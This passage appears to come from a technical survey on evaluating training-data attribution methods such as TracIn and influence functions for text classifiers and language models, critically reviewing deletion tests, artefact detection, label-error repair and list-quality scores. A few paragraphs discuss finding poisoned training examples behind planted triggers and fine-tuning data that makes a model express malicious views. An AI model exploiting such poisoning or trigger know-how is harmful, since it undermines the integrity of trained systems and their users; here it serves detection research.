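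Another approach is to familiarize the classifier with masked text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) includes masked texts when fine-tuning RoBERTa and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also relies on fine-tuning. For training-data attribution, this works best if the developer plans it from the start, because fine-tuning an existing classifier on masked text produces a different model with its own training history, which the old TracIn scores don't describe.

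Retraining on data with the top-ranked words removed can mislead in a different way, as Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. If the words that support each review's label are removed, negative reviews keep stray words of praise such as "great", and positive reviews keep stray complaints such as "slow". A new classifier can learn that "great" means negative and "slow" means positive, and still do well. The explanation then looks poor because it identified the supporting words correctly. Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked parts and removing the rest, then fine-tuning only the output layer, which was about 100 times faster than full retraining.

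*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) tests attribution methods without deleting any text. It joins sentences with different labels into one text and checks which sentences the attribution method picks out as evidence for or against a label. If the example review is joined to a positive one, the evidence for "negative" should lie in the example review and the evidence against it in the other. The score is the share of all attribution that falls in the correct sentence, after adjusting for sentence length. With 0.6 for and 0.1 against in the negative sentence, and 0.2 for and 0.3 against in the positive one, the score is 0.9 out of 1.2, or 75%. The test uses only sentences that the classifier labels correctly on their own. Among six input-attribution methods on three classification tasks, integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to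 the real one, did best overall.

The same test would suit TracIn<sup>++</sup>, whose choice of test span needs to be checked. The check would be coarse, because it would show whether a method finds the right sentence but not the right phrase within it. A text that criticizes and praises a film in consecutive sentences may also be unlike the texts the classifier was trained on.

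## Finding artefacts and wrong labels that are already known

In most of the tests so far, nobody knew which training texts or words a prediction depended on. Researchers can avoid this problem by using data with a flaw that they planted or that earlier work exposed. They train a classifier on the flawed data, check that it learned the flaw, and see whether they can use the attribution scores to find the responsible examples or words.

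Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set out a strict version of this design for image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a signal, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays, to the training images of one class. To check that the model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had put in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class trained with the signal. They classed a model as flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they also required a normal model with a rate below 10% for every signal and class.

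The same design would work for text. An analyst could insert "Tuesday" into 500 negative training reviews and check that adding "Tuesday" to positive test reviews turns most predictions negative. For those test reviews, the attribution scores should place the altered training reviews near the top. The comparison classifier would learn from data in which "Tuesday" is equally common in positive and negative reviews. If its top-ranked reviews contain "Tuesday" as often as the first classifier's do, the ranking reflects shared vocabulary and not what the classifier learned.

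### The word-overlap artefact

Han and colleagues used influence functions to look for the word-overlap artefact in natural language inference, which the HANS sentence pairs expose. They first checked whether the scores predicted the effects of retraining. They trained each BERT classifier on 10,000 examples, reaching 89.6% accuracy on sentiment and 84.6% on a two-label version of MNLI. For each test text, they then removed a tenth of the training examples and retrained with five seeds.

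| Training examples removed | Change in confidence, sentiment | Change in confidence, inference |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest supporters of the prediction | −6.00% (±1.12) | −11.62% (±2.09) |
| Strongest opponents | +0.17% (±0.50) | +2.01% (±1.44) |
| Scores closest to zero | −1.30% (±0.54) | +1.01% (±0.97) |
| Random | −1.67% (±0.54) | +0.13% (±1.07) |

The changes go in the expected directions, and removing the supporters clearly has more effect than removing random examples. But the test shares two weaknesses with the other deletion tests on BERT. Each removal took out 1,000 examples, far more than a person would read, and the random examples were chosen without regard to their labels.

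To extend their comparison with input attribution, Han and colleagues took the word that most supported each prediction and found the training examples that contained it and carried the predicted label. For sentiment analysis, these examples had relatively high influence scores. For natural language inference, the pattern was reversed, as in the earlier word-deletion test. Han and colleagues suggest that influence functions suit inference better because the answer depends on how several words relate, which scores for single words can't express. But the disagreement alone doesn't show which method is right.

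In one test example, the classifier had to decide whether "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary." It correctly answered yes. The training examples that most strongly supported this answer included the pair "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price", which is on an unrelated subject but also repeats words in a different order. The classifier may therefore have reached its answer by counting shared words.

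To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to the training pairs for each test pair:

$$\text{overlap} \approx a s^2 + b s + c$$

Here *s* is a training pair's influence score in standard deviations, and overlap is the share of words that its two sentences have in common. If *a* is positive, strong supporters and strong opponents both have more overlap than pairs with scores near zero. *a* averaged about 0.0033 for 30 test pairs from HANS, compared with only 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. Ignoring the middle term, the HANS value means that a training pair with a score ten standard deviations from the mean would have an overlap 0.33 higher than a pair with a mean score.

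The coefficient was almost identical whether the classifier predicted "follows" (0.00328) or "does not follow" (0.00330). Han and colleagues conclude that the model detected the overlap in both cases. But influential training pairs may simply resemble the test pair, and every HANS pair has complete overlap. In that case, the coefficient would describe the test text rather than the reason for the decision.

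They also negated the second sentence of the test text, for example changing "saw the professor" to "did not see the professor". The overlap coefficient dropped from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the negation coefficient rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. This fits their view that two artefacts compete, but resemblance between the test and training texts would produce the same shift, because the new test text contains a negation.

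Han and colleagues say that finding an artefact in the most influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that the model used it. Even "necessary" seems too strong, because the scores are only estimates. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiment with handwritten zeros, for example, influence functions ranked photographs of frogs above the zeros that had caused the prediction. An analyst who doesn't find an artefact in the top-ranked texts therefore can't rule out that the model used it.

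### Words inside the influential training texts

Han and colleagues knew to look for overlap. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, wanted to make unfamiliar patterns easier to notice. Their method, training-feature attribution, first ranks the training texts for a test prediction and then scores the words inside the influential ones. If *I* is the influence of training text *z*, and the embedding *e* of a word *w* in that text has *d* entries, the word's score is

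$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\partial I(z, z_{\text{test}})}{\partial e_j(w)}$$

The score estimates how the training text's influence would change if every entry of the word's embedding rose slightly. This direction is rather arbitrary, as it is for the word scores of Meng and colleagues. But unlike TracIn-WE, the method can highlight a training word that doesn't occur in the test text.

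An analyst can read the highlighted texts or count which words most often rank highest in the strongest supporters and opponents. The analyst can also train a small word-count classifier to distinguish the most influential texts from the least influential, and look at the words with the largest weights. Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked the training texts by similarity or by relative influence, a variant of influence functions that gives less weight to examples with high losses. They did not test TracIn.

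Their first case was a known artefact in IMDB film reviews, some of which contain a rating such as "8/10". They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and altered the ratings in 100 test reviews. Removing the rating flipped 9% of the predictions, and subtracting it from 10 flipped 34%. Setting it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones flipped 38%.

They then checked how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the top five words for a test review. Input attribution listed one for 64% or 78% of the reviews, depending on the method. The six variants of training-feature attribution ranged from 48% to 99%. The best variants listed a rating for nearly every review, although most predictions stayed the same even under the most extreme change. The ratings may still have contributed to the predictions, because the probabilities also fell. But the researchers didn't compare against a classifier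 that ignores ratings, so it's unclear how often the method would have listed numbers anyway.

On HANS, they checked whether the top-scoring word in an influential training pair occurred in both of the pair's sentences. It did in up to 81% of cases when they ranked training pairs by similarity and in at most 40% when they ranked them by relative influence, compared with 17% for random words. Similarity had also done well in their earlier HANS test.

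Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for artefacts that nobody had reported, and tested their suspicions by altering the test texts. In a classifier of hateful and offensive tweets, reading the influential training tweets revealed nothing obvious. Counting the top-scoring words in them, after excluding known terms of abuse, produced "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". They masked each of these in the test tweets:

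| Masked token | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| "white" | 33.3% |
| "you" | 13.6% |
| "is" | 12.5% |
| "@" | 10.5% |
| "!" | 7.6% |
| "trash" | 5.0% |
| Random token | 1.8% |

The selected tokens pass this comparison with random masking, which is missing for TracIn. But ordinary input attribution did about as well. Masking its six tokens, which included the full stop and "the", changed 11.2% of predictions on average, compared with 13.8% for the six in the table. "White" and "trash" may not be artefacts, since together they form an insult. Because the training tweets were left unchanged, the test confirms only that the classifier reacts to these tokens, not that it learned to do so from the selected tweets.

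On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, a list of influential training examples led to a real weakness that nobody had planted. The influential questions often had the same form as the misclassified one, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Changing this to "Is X and Y the same?" should leave every answer unchanged, but 10% flipped. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but only 23% flipped.

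Nine graduate students then tried to find artefacts planted in film reviews. These were adjectives such as "mysterious", first names or pronouns that revealed the label in the training data. For each type of explanation, a student saw ten misclassified reviews and could test the classifier on new text. The students identified 3.7% of the artefacts from influential reviews alone, 31.6% from highlighted words in the test reviews, and 47.0% from highlighted words in the influential reviews. They queried the classifier an average of 6, 22 and 29 times respectively, so the better explanations may have helped partly by giving them something to test.

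The study is encouraging but very small, and the students knew they were looking for words. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who saw influential training images as the explanation gave both the normal and the flawed model a median rating of 3, even when they knew which signals to watch for.

### Wrong labels behind a classifier's errors

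*Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, the 2023 study of offensive comments mentioned earlier, used TracIn to repair training data. The classifiers were the language models T5 Base (220 million parameters), T5 XXL (11 billion) and PaLM (62 billion). Training adjusted only a "soft prompt", ten artificial word embeddings placed before the text, so the gradients were short enough to compare without compression.

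The researchers flipped 30% of the labels in a training set of 1,000 comments and then ran ten rounds of repair:

1. Train the soft prompt on the current labels.
2. Classify 500 correctly labelled validation comments and keep the errors.
3. Find the three most influential training comments for each error, using the cosine version of TracIn.
4. Switch the labels of the 20 training comments that come up most often.

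They compared this with choosing comments at random and with choosing the comments that a separate sentence encoder placed closest in meaning to the errors. The table gives average precision, which summarises how well a classifier separates offensive from harmless comments. A perfect classifier scores 1. For the repaired data, the table gives the best result over the rounds. In the "adversarial" data, people wrote offensive comments that a classifier might miss.

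| Data and model | Clean labels | 30% wrong | Random choice | Closest in meaning | TracIn | Wrong labels found by TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, T5 Base | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 43% |
| Standard, T5 XXL | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 53% |
| Standard, PaLM | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 40% |
| Adversarial, T5 Base | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 39% |
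| Adversarial, T5 XXL | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 38% |
| Adversarial, PaLM | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 39% |

TracIn recovered between 49% and 61% of the lost performance. Its gain over the two alternatives was large for the T5 models and small for PaLM, which had lost much less performance. Both alternatives found only about a fifth of the wrong labels. Further tests on T5 Base gave similar results with as few as 300 validation comments, and with dot products instead of cosines. Removing the comments worked somewhat less well than relabelling them.

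The figures in the last column seem to be shares of all 300 wrong labels. The paper's formula instead defines them as the share of selected comments that had wrong labels, but random selection would then score about 30%, not 20%, and the accompanying explanation uses 60 out of 300. For T5 Base on the adversarial data, 39% is 117 wrong labels. Ten rounds switch 200 labels, so if no comment came up twice, the procedure also made 83 correct labels wrong, and the number of wrong labels fell from 300 to 266.

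Surprisingly, such a small net improvement nearly tripled the average precision. One reason may be that the best round came early, since nearly all the comments selected in the first round had wrong labels. TracIn may also have found the wrong labels that did the most damage. Reporting the best round makes every method look better, including random choice, which scored higher than the unrepaired data in half of the rows.

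The comparison with the sentence encoder is less informative than it looks. TracIn's gradients depend on the training labels, but the encoder uses only the text, so its similarity scores can't distinguish wrong labels from right ones. A fairer baseline would pick the training comments that are closest in meaning to the validation comment but whose labels disagree with its correct label. The procedure also uses 3,000 validation comments, three times the size of the training set, and assumes that their labels are correct. The study doesn't include the obvious alternative of training on some of those comments directly.

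This experiment comes closer to explanation than sorting by self-influence, because it starts from particular errors. But it pools the errors and doesn't show whether correcting a label fixed the error used to find it. Schioppa and colleagues checked this in their correction experiment, but only for 14 comments.

### Random flips and human mistakes

Flipping labels at random is still a common test. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025), for example, flips 20% of the labels in five text datasets and measures how well influence scores separate the flipped labels from the rest. But Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) showed in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* that random flips are easier to find than the mistakes people make. They created realistic errors by replacing a dataset's final labels with those of individual annotators who had disagreed.

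In their part-of-speech data, random errors had distinctly high losses, while the losses of human errors overlapped heavily with those of correct labels. People tend to mislabel ambiguous texts, and to do so consistently, so a model can learn the mistakes as if they were a rule. For instance, an annotator who misses sarcasm will label many sarcastic reviews positive. Accuracy on correctly labelled test data fell steadily as the share of human errors grew, but stayed high with random errors. Self-influence depends on how badly the model fits a label, so it should also detect human errors less reliably than random ones.

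Chong and colleagues also found that sorting texts by their loss under a model that had not trained on them beat more complicated methods of finding errors. Attribution methods should also beat this baseline before anyone uses them to clean data.

The most recent comparison, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), covers nine text settings, some with human errors and others with random flips, at error rates of about 40%. It measures the probability that a wrongly labelled text scores higher than a correctly labelled one, so guessing gives 0.5. Self-influence summed over TracIn's checkpoints averaged 0.760. Self-influence at the final checkpoint, the loss and other standard scores from the finished model averaged only 0.53 to 0.58, because by then the models had learned the wrong labels.

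Li and colleagues' method needs only the finished model. It records which parameters a text's gradient affects most, ignoring the gradient's overall size, and flags the text if this pattern fits another label better than its own. It averaged 0.723, not significantly different from TracIn. In their image tests, the plain loss after two passes through the data beat TracIn in seven of the eight settings where they compared the two. This suggests much of TracIn's success at finding wrong labels comes from using the model early in training, before it has learned those labels, rather than from anything specific to gradients.

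### Bad data in general and the cause of one prediction

Pruthi and colleagues list explaining a prediction and finding mislabelled examples as separate uses of TracIn. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the difference as whether an example affects many predictions or mainly a few. The training reviews that led to the prediction for "we never feel anything for these characters" may all be labelled correctly, and a search for bad data would then miss them.

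Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, deliberately move away from single outputs. They fine-tuned language models of seven and eight billion parameters on datasets in which half the responses were harmful or wrong, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Such data can make a model express malicious views on unrelated subjects. To find the responsible examples, they replaced the test gradient in the influence function with the gradient of a concept's activation:

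$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here *a* is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer, and *v* is a direction in that layer associated with a trait such as "evil". The score estimates how much a training example strengthens the trait when the model processes the test text.

Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining gave results that another language model judged less malicious, and the new concept scores worked better for this than ordinary influence functions. One test output recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked it to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while the concept scores linked it to data about oppression and crime. The second list is more useful for removing the trait, but it isn't necessarily a more faithful explanation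 of that output, which did contain the legal language.

These experiments also show that a known flaw doesn't always identify precisely which examples matter. Some of the harmful examples contributed much more than others, and training on the top-ranked 10% to 20% could produce a more malicious model than training on everything. A ranking that puts all the harmful examples first would get a perfect score for detection without showing which ones mattered. Kowal and colleagues could find this out because they also retrained the model on the top-ranked examples.

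Planted triggers provide a clearer cause. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that their cosine version of TracIn often found every malicious training example in attacks on text, image and speech classifiers. These attacks have to work through a small number of examples, whereas a natural artefact such as word overlap may be spread across thousands of training pairs, each with a tiny effect. Success with triggers therefore shows that a method can find a cause concentrated in a few examples, but most ordinary predictions may not have such a cause.

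## Whether a few top-ranked examples make a good explanation

Someone who wants to understand one prediction can read perhaps five or ten training texts. Even when the whole training set is ranked well, the top few texts can make a poor explanation, because the same few unusual texts rank high for many predictions and the top texts for a single prediction are often near-copies of one another.

### The same outliers on many lists

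In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) counted how often influence functions return the same examples. They classified 10,000 test images of handwritten digits with logistic regression and listed the five training images that most strongly supported each prediction. The lists had 50,000 places in total but contained only 4,984 different images. The classifier gave these images' labels an average probability of just 0.27, so many were probably mislabelled or badly written.

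Such images recur because they move the parameters a long way, which changes the loss on almost everything. Barshan and colleagues therefore looked for the training example that would change the test loss most if the model could change only by a fixed small amount. Changing an example's weight by ε moves the parameters by ε times the length of *H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*z*). If the movement can't exceed δ, the largest allowed ε is δ divided by that length. The resulting change in test loss is proportional to

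$$\frac{\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)}{\lVert H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z) \rVert}$$

Relative influence has two versions. One limits the change in the model's parameters, and the other limits the change in its losses by dividing the influence score by the square root of the example's self-influence. Without the Hessian, both versions rank examples by the cosine of the gradients, exactly as scaled TracIn does at a single checkpoint.

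The second version's digit lists contained 30,431 different images, with an average probability of 0.93. To see what was lost in exchange for this variety, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked image for each of 100 test digits, one at a time, and retrained with the same seed.

| How they chose the removed image | Rise in test loss | Distance the parameters moved | Overall change in training losses |
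|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence, parameters limited | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Relative influence, losses limited | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

Relative influence kept about 80% of the effect on the test digit but only about a tenth of the effect on everything else. The standard errors of the test-loss figures are around 0.0025, so the 20% reduction could be due to chance.

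Barshan and colleagues' text example is a network that guesses the language of a surname. It correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. To explain this, influence functions selected Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai", while relative influence selected "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other names ending in "kov". The second list is much easier to accept as a reason. But the retraining test covered only digits, so it isn't known which names mattered more to this prediction. They also point out that someone cleaning a dataset may want to see both lists.

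### Lists that repeat themselves

TracInCP tends to rank redundant reviews close together, which helps in a deletion test but wastes space in a list of ten examples. Word search has the same problem. In one example from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, a word search for the source of the statement that the composer Kenneth Leighton plays the piano returned the same sentence three times, with a different word masked each time. All three results counted as correct, but the second and third add nothing for a reader.

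To avoid repetition, one has to choose the examples as a set. Two existing methods, DIVINE and AIDE, add a bonus for diversity to the influence scores. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, object that the most distinctive examples are often outliers, so the bonus can bring back the first problem. They prefer coverage, which means choosing a few examples that together resemble as many of the other highly ranked examples as possible. The coverage of a set *S* is

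$$F(S) = \sum_{i \in V} \max_{j \in S}\, \text{sim}(i, j)$$

Here *V* is the pool of candidates, and sim is the similarity between two candidates. Suppose the pool contains two near-copies, A and B, with a similarity of 0.9, and a different text C with a similarity of 0.1 to each. Choosing A alone gives a coverage of 1 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.0. Adding B raises it to 2.1 and adding C raises it to 2.9, so C is the better second choice. A setting λ determines how much coverage counts, from 0 (influence only) to 1 (coverage only).

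Top-ranked examples can be repetitive and still explain a prediction well. If a classifier learned from 300 reviews that "never feel" signals a negative review, a list of ten such reviews accurately shows the cause, and a more varied list would hide how common the pattern is. Showing one review with a note that 299 others resemble it would be better than either list.

### Checking labels and randomised models

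Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, proposed three minimum requirements, which one can check without leaving out training examples and retraining:

- **Identical class:** the top-ranked training example has the label that the model predicted.
- **Identical subclass:** the researchers merge the original classes at random into two, train on the merged labels, and check that the top-ranked example comes from the same original class as the test example.
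- **Model randomisation:** rankings from the trained model and from one with random parameters have a correlation near zero. Pezeshkpour and colleagues later used this test too.

The text datasets were TREC, which contains questions of six types, and AG News, which contains news articles on four topics. The table shows how often each method passed with an LSTM, an older type of language network. "All ten" means the top ten examples all had the predicted label.

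| Ranking method | TREC, label | TREC, all ten | TREC, subclass | AG News, label | AG News, all ten | AG News, subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 29% | 0% | 31% | 24% | 0% | 25% |
| Gradient dot product | 49% | 11% | 45% | 76% | 55% | 50% |
| Gradient cosine | 100% | 96% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Cosine of last-layer representations | 89% | 69% | 75% | 85% | 51% | 54% |
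| Cosine of input texts, without the model | 73% | 24% | 82% | 47% | 1% | 49% |

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) explains that when classes are equally common, a random ranking passes the label test with probability one divided by the number of classes. On AG News that is 25%, and influence functions did no better. Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures to a few training examples with very large gradients, which also affect unscaled TracIn.

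The perfect results for the gradient cosine are less impressive than they look. For a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that

$$\cos\big(\nabla L(z), \nabla L(z')\big) = \cos(r, r') \times \cos(x, x')$$

where *x* is the input and *r* is the list of predicted probabilities minus 1 for the example's own label. With two labels, cos(*r*, *r*′) is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. Word counts are never negative, so cos(*x*, *x*′) can't be negative either, and a text with the wrong label can never outrank one with the right label. The method passes because the label is part of the gradient. An arbitrary list of training texts with the predicted label would pass as well, and a list of random numbers would pass the randomisation test. Failing these tests is a good reason to reject a method, but passing them is little evidence that a list is faithful.

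The subclass test is harder because the labels don't identify the subclass. On TREC, the gradient cosine did no better than comparing the input texts without the model. On AG News, it scored 65%, while a method that matched only the merged label would score about 50% if each merged class held two topics. All of its top ten examples came from the right topic for only 4% of the test texts. These results use gradients at the final parameters, so they apply to TracIn with one checkpoint.

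### Stating a fact and changing the output

In 2022, *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* compared TracIn with BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 580 million parameters on Wikipedia sentences and selected facts that it got wrong before this training and right afterwards. They treated the sentences that state a fact as its true sources.

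The comparison used the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first true source. BM25 scored 0.78, while the cosine version of TracIn scored 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning and 0.62 with checkpoints from the original training. TracIn scored lower even though it had the advantage of ranking only a shortlist that included every true source.

On invented facts, TracIn did better than the word-search method BM25, reversing the order from the Wikipedia test. The same invented thing might appear as "entity-4" in one sentence and "IV-entity" in another. TracIn always ranked a true source first, and 99.5% of its top ten results were true sources, compared with 52% for BM25. The Wikipedia test had favoured word search because wording was repeated, and the model may already have partly known many of the real facts.

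The comparison also assumes that a model learns a fact mainly from sentences that state it. Two years later, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* tested this on an eight-billion-parameter model and its 365 million training passages. The researchers took one more training step on each retrieved passage, measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose, and averaged the increase over the top ten passages.

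| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of passages stating the fact | Rise in probability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 1.95 |
| TrackStar, a refined cosine method | 0.338 | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages from the cosine methods changed the output more. Measuring the change in output favours gradient methods, because they estimate the effect of one step from the final parameters. Still, the result agrees with Park and colleagues' retraining test, where removing the sentences that state the facts did less damage than removing those chosen with TRAK.

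A faithful list of top-ranked examples can look wrong, so a reader can't tell from the list alone whether a strange example influenced the model or was ranked highly by mistake. When the model correctly stated that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top-ranked passage was about a professor in California who is also called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name, in which case the passage is a good explanation. But when the model answered that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertised a comics podcast, and the researchers consider such results noise.

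Gradient similarity can also depend on how closely the query resembles a training text. *Select or Project?*, a master's thesis by Hinterleitner (2025), matched paraphrased training examples to their originals by the cosine similarity of their gradients in a model with about a billion parameters. This worked well, but when the query was text the model had generated, the average accuracy of individual parts of the network stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing.

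### Scoring the list as a whole

Schoenegger and Roth introduced a score for a complete list, which they call selection relevance. It measures how well a weighted sum of the selected examples' gradients reconstructs the test gradient. If *g* is the test gradient, *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>k</sub> are the selected gradients and *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>k</sub> are their weights, the score is

$$10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g - \sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i a_i \big\rVert^2}\ \text{dB}, \qquad t_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i = 1$$

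The averages are over test examples. At 0 dB, the reconstruction has the same squared error as a gradient of zero. The error is a tenth of that at 10 dB and ten times that at −10 dB. Near-copies add little to a reconstruction, so in principle the score accounts for redundancy.

They fine-tuned three language models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, on the Tulu 3 instruction data. For 1,000 separate test examples, they ranked 86,600 of the training examples in three ways, using DataInf (an approximation of influence functions), LESS (which measures gradient similarity) and BM25. The gradients covered only LoRA layers, small sets of extra parameters trained in place of the full model. The table gives the average scores for lists of ten.

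| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.87 | −22.28 | 22.24 |
| Most influential, with coverage (λ = 0.5) | −20.26 | −20.21 | 30.00 |
| Coverage only, among the 100 most influential | −19.54 | −19.28 | 15.50 |
| DIVINE, most influential | −17.31 | −19.63 | 23.77 |
| AIDE | −20.70 | −20.39 | 22.08 |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Least influential | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

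The "most influential" examples are those with the largest absolute scores. Choosing only examples that support the output made little difference, with −21.52 for DataInf and −21.81 for LESS. Coverage improved the lists by two or three decibels, but they still scored far below random lists. Taken at face value, these results mean that ten random training examples explain an output much better than the ten a gradient method ranks highest.

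### What the score measures

That conclusion depends heavily on the rule that the weights sum to one. Suppose a classifier gives the label of "we never feel anything for these characters" a probability of 0.95, and the list contains one training review whose gradient points in the same direction. If the classifier gives that review's label a probability of only 0.02, its gradient could be about 20 times as long (0.98 against 0.05). A weight of about 0.05 would then reconstruct the test gradient perfectly. But with a single example the weight has to be 1, and the score is −25 dB. An unrelated review with a gradient near zero would score higher, at about 0 dB.

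If all the gradients had the same length, no list could score below −6 dB, because a weighted average of them can't be longer than the gradients themselves. Scores around −22 dB therefore mean that the selected gradients were typically more than ten times as long as the test gradient. Schoenegger and Roth normalised the gradients to compute the rankings, but they can't have done so for the reconstruction. The low scores are due to this mismatch in length, so we can't use them to judge whether the examples were irrelevant.

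The good result for the least influential examples has the same cause. Ten gradients close to zero would produce a score of −0.14 dB, and an empty list would score 0. Schoenegger and Roth defend the result by arguing that removing such examples is least likely to change the prediction, but an example that doesn't affect a prediction can't explain it.

The method for computing the weights adds another distortion. It first finds the best weights without any restrictions, then moves them to the nearest allowed values. For ten unrelated examples, the best unrestricted weights are close to zero, and the nearest allowed values are close to 0.1 each. In the reported statistics, 99% of the weights are above zero and the weight vector has a length of 0.34, compared with 0.32 for ten equal weights. If these statistics describe lists of ten, the score mostly compares the test gradient with a plain average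 of the selected examples' gradients.

Schoenegger and Roth also tried other rules, including one that drops the requirement that weights sum to one and one with no restrictions. In preliminary experiments, they saw no substantial differences in the final rankings, but their appendix gives statistics about the weights, not the scores. Without the sum requirement, all the weights can be zero, so the best reconstruction never scores below 0 dB. If random lists still scored higher than the most influential ones without that requirement, the case against the gradient rankings would be much stronger.

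Short gradients can't explain BM25's 22.24 dB, because it corresponds to a squared error of only 0.6%. Copies of test examples in the training data might explain it, since a copy can receive a weight of 1 and reconstruct the gradient almost perfectly, and a few such cases could dominate an average taken in decibels. But LESS ranks by gradient similarity and should put those copies first, so its poor result would be puzzling. LESS rescales training gradients to allow for the optimiser, so the ranking and the score may have used different gradients. Schoenegger and Roth leave the cause of the gradient methods' poor results to future work.

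They checked the score by training each model for one step on the selected examples and measuring whether its original output became more probable than after a step on random examples. Across all lists, the rank correlation between this effect and the score was only 0.09. They expected low-scoring lists to have no consistent effect, so they also calculated the correlation for just the lists scoring above 0 dB, where it was 0.58.

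That figure combines very different results. Above 0 dB, the correlation for BM25 lists ranged from 0.48 to 0.53 across models. For DataInf and LESS, it was negative in all three models, ranging from −0.06 to −0.42. The score may therefore help compare lists from a word search, but this test does not support using it to choose among lists from gradient methods.

The experiments also don't show how well TracIn would work on text classifiers, because they cover only generated responses and gradients from the final model. Schoenegger and Roth suggest testing methods that use several checkpoints, as TracIn does, next. A classifier's gradient also depends on the label, so ten random texts would be too weak a comparison. A fairer test would use ten random texts with the predicted label and scale every gradient to length one before the reconstruction.
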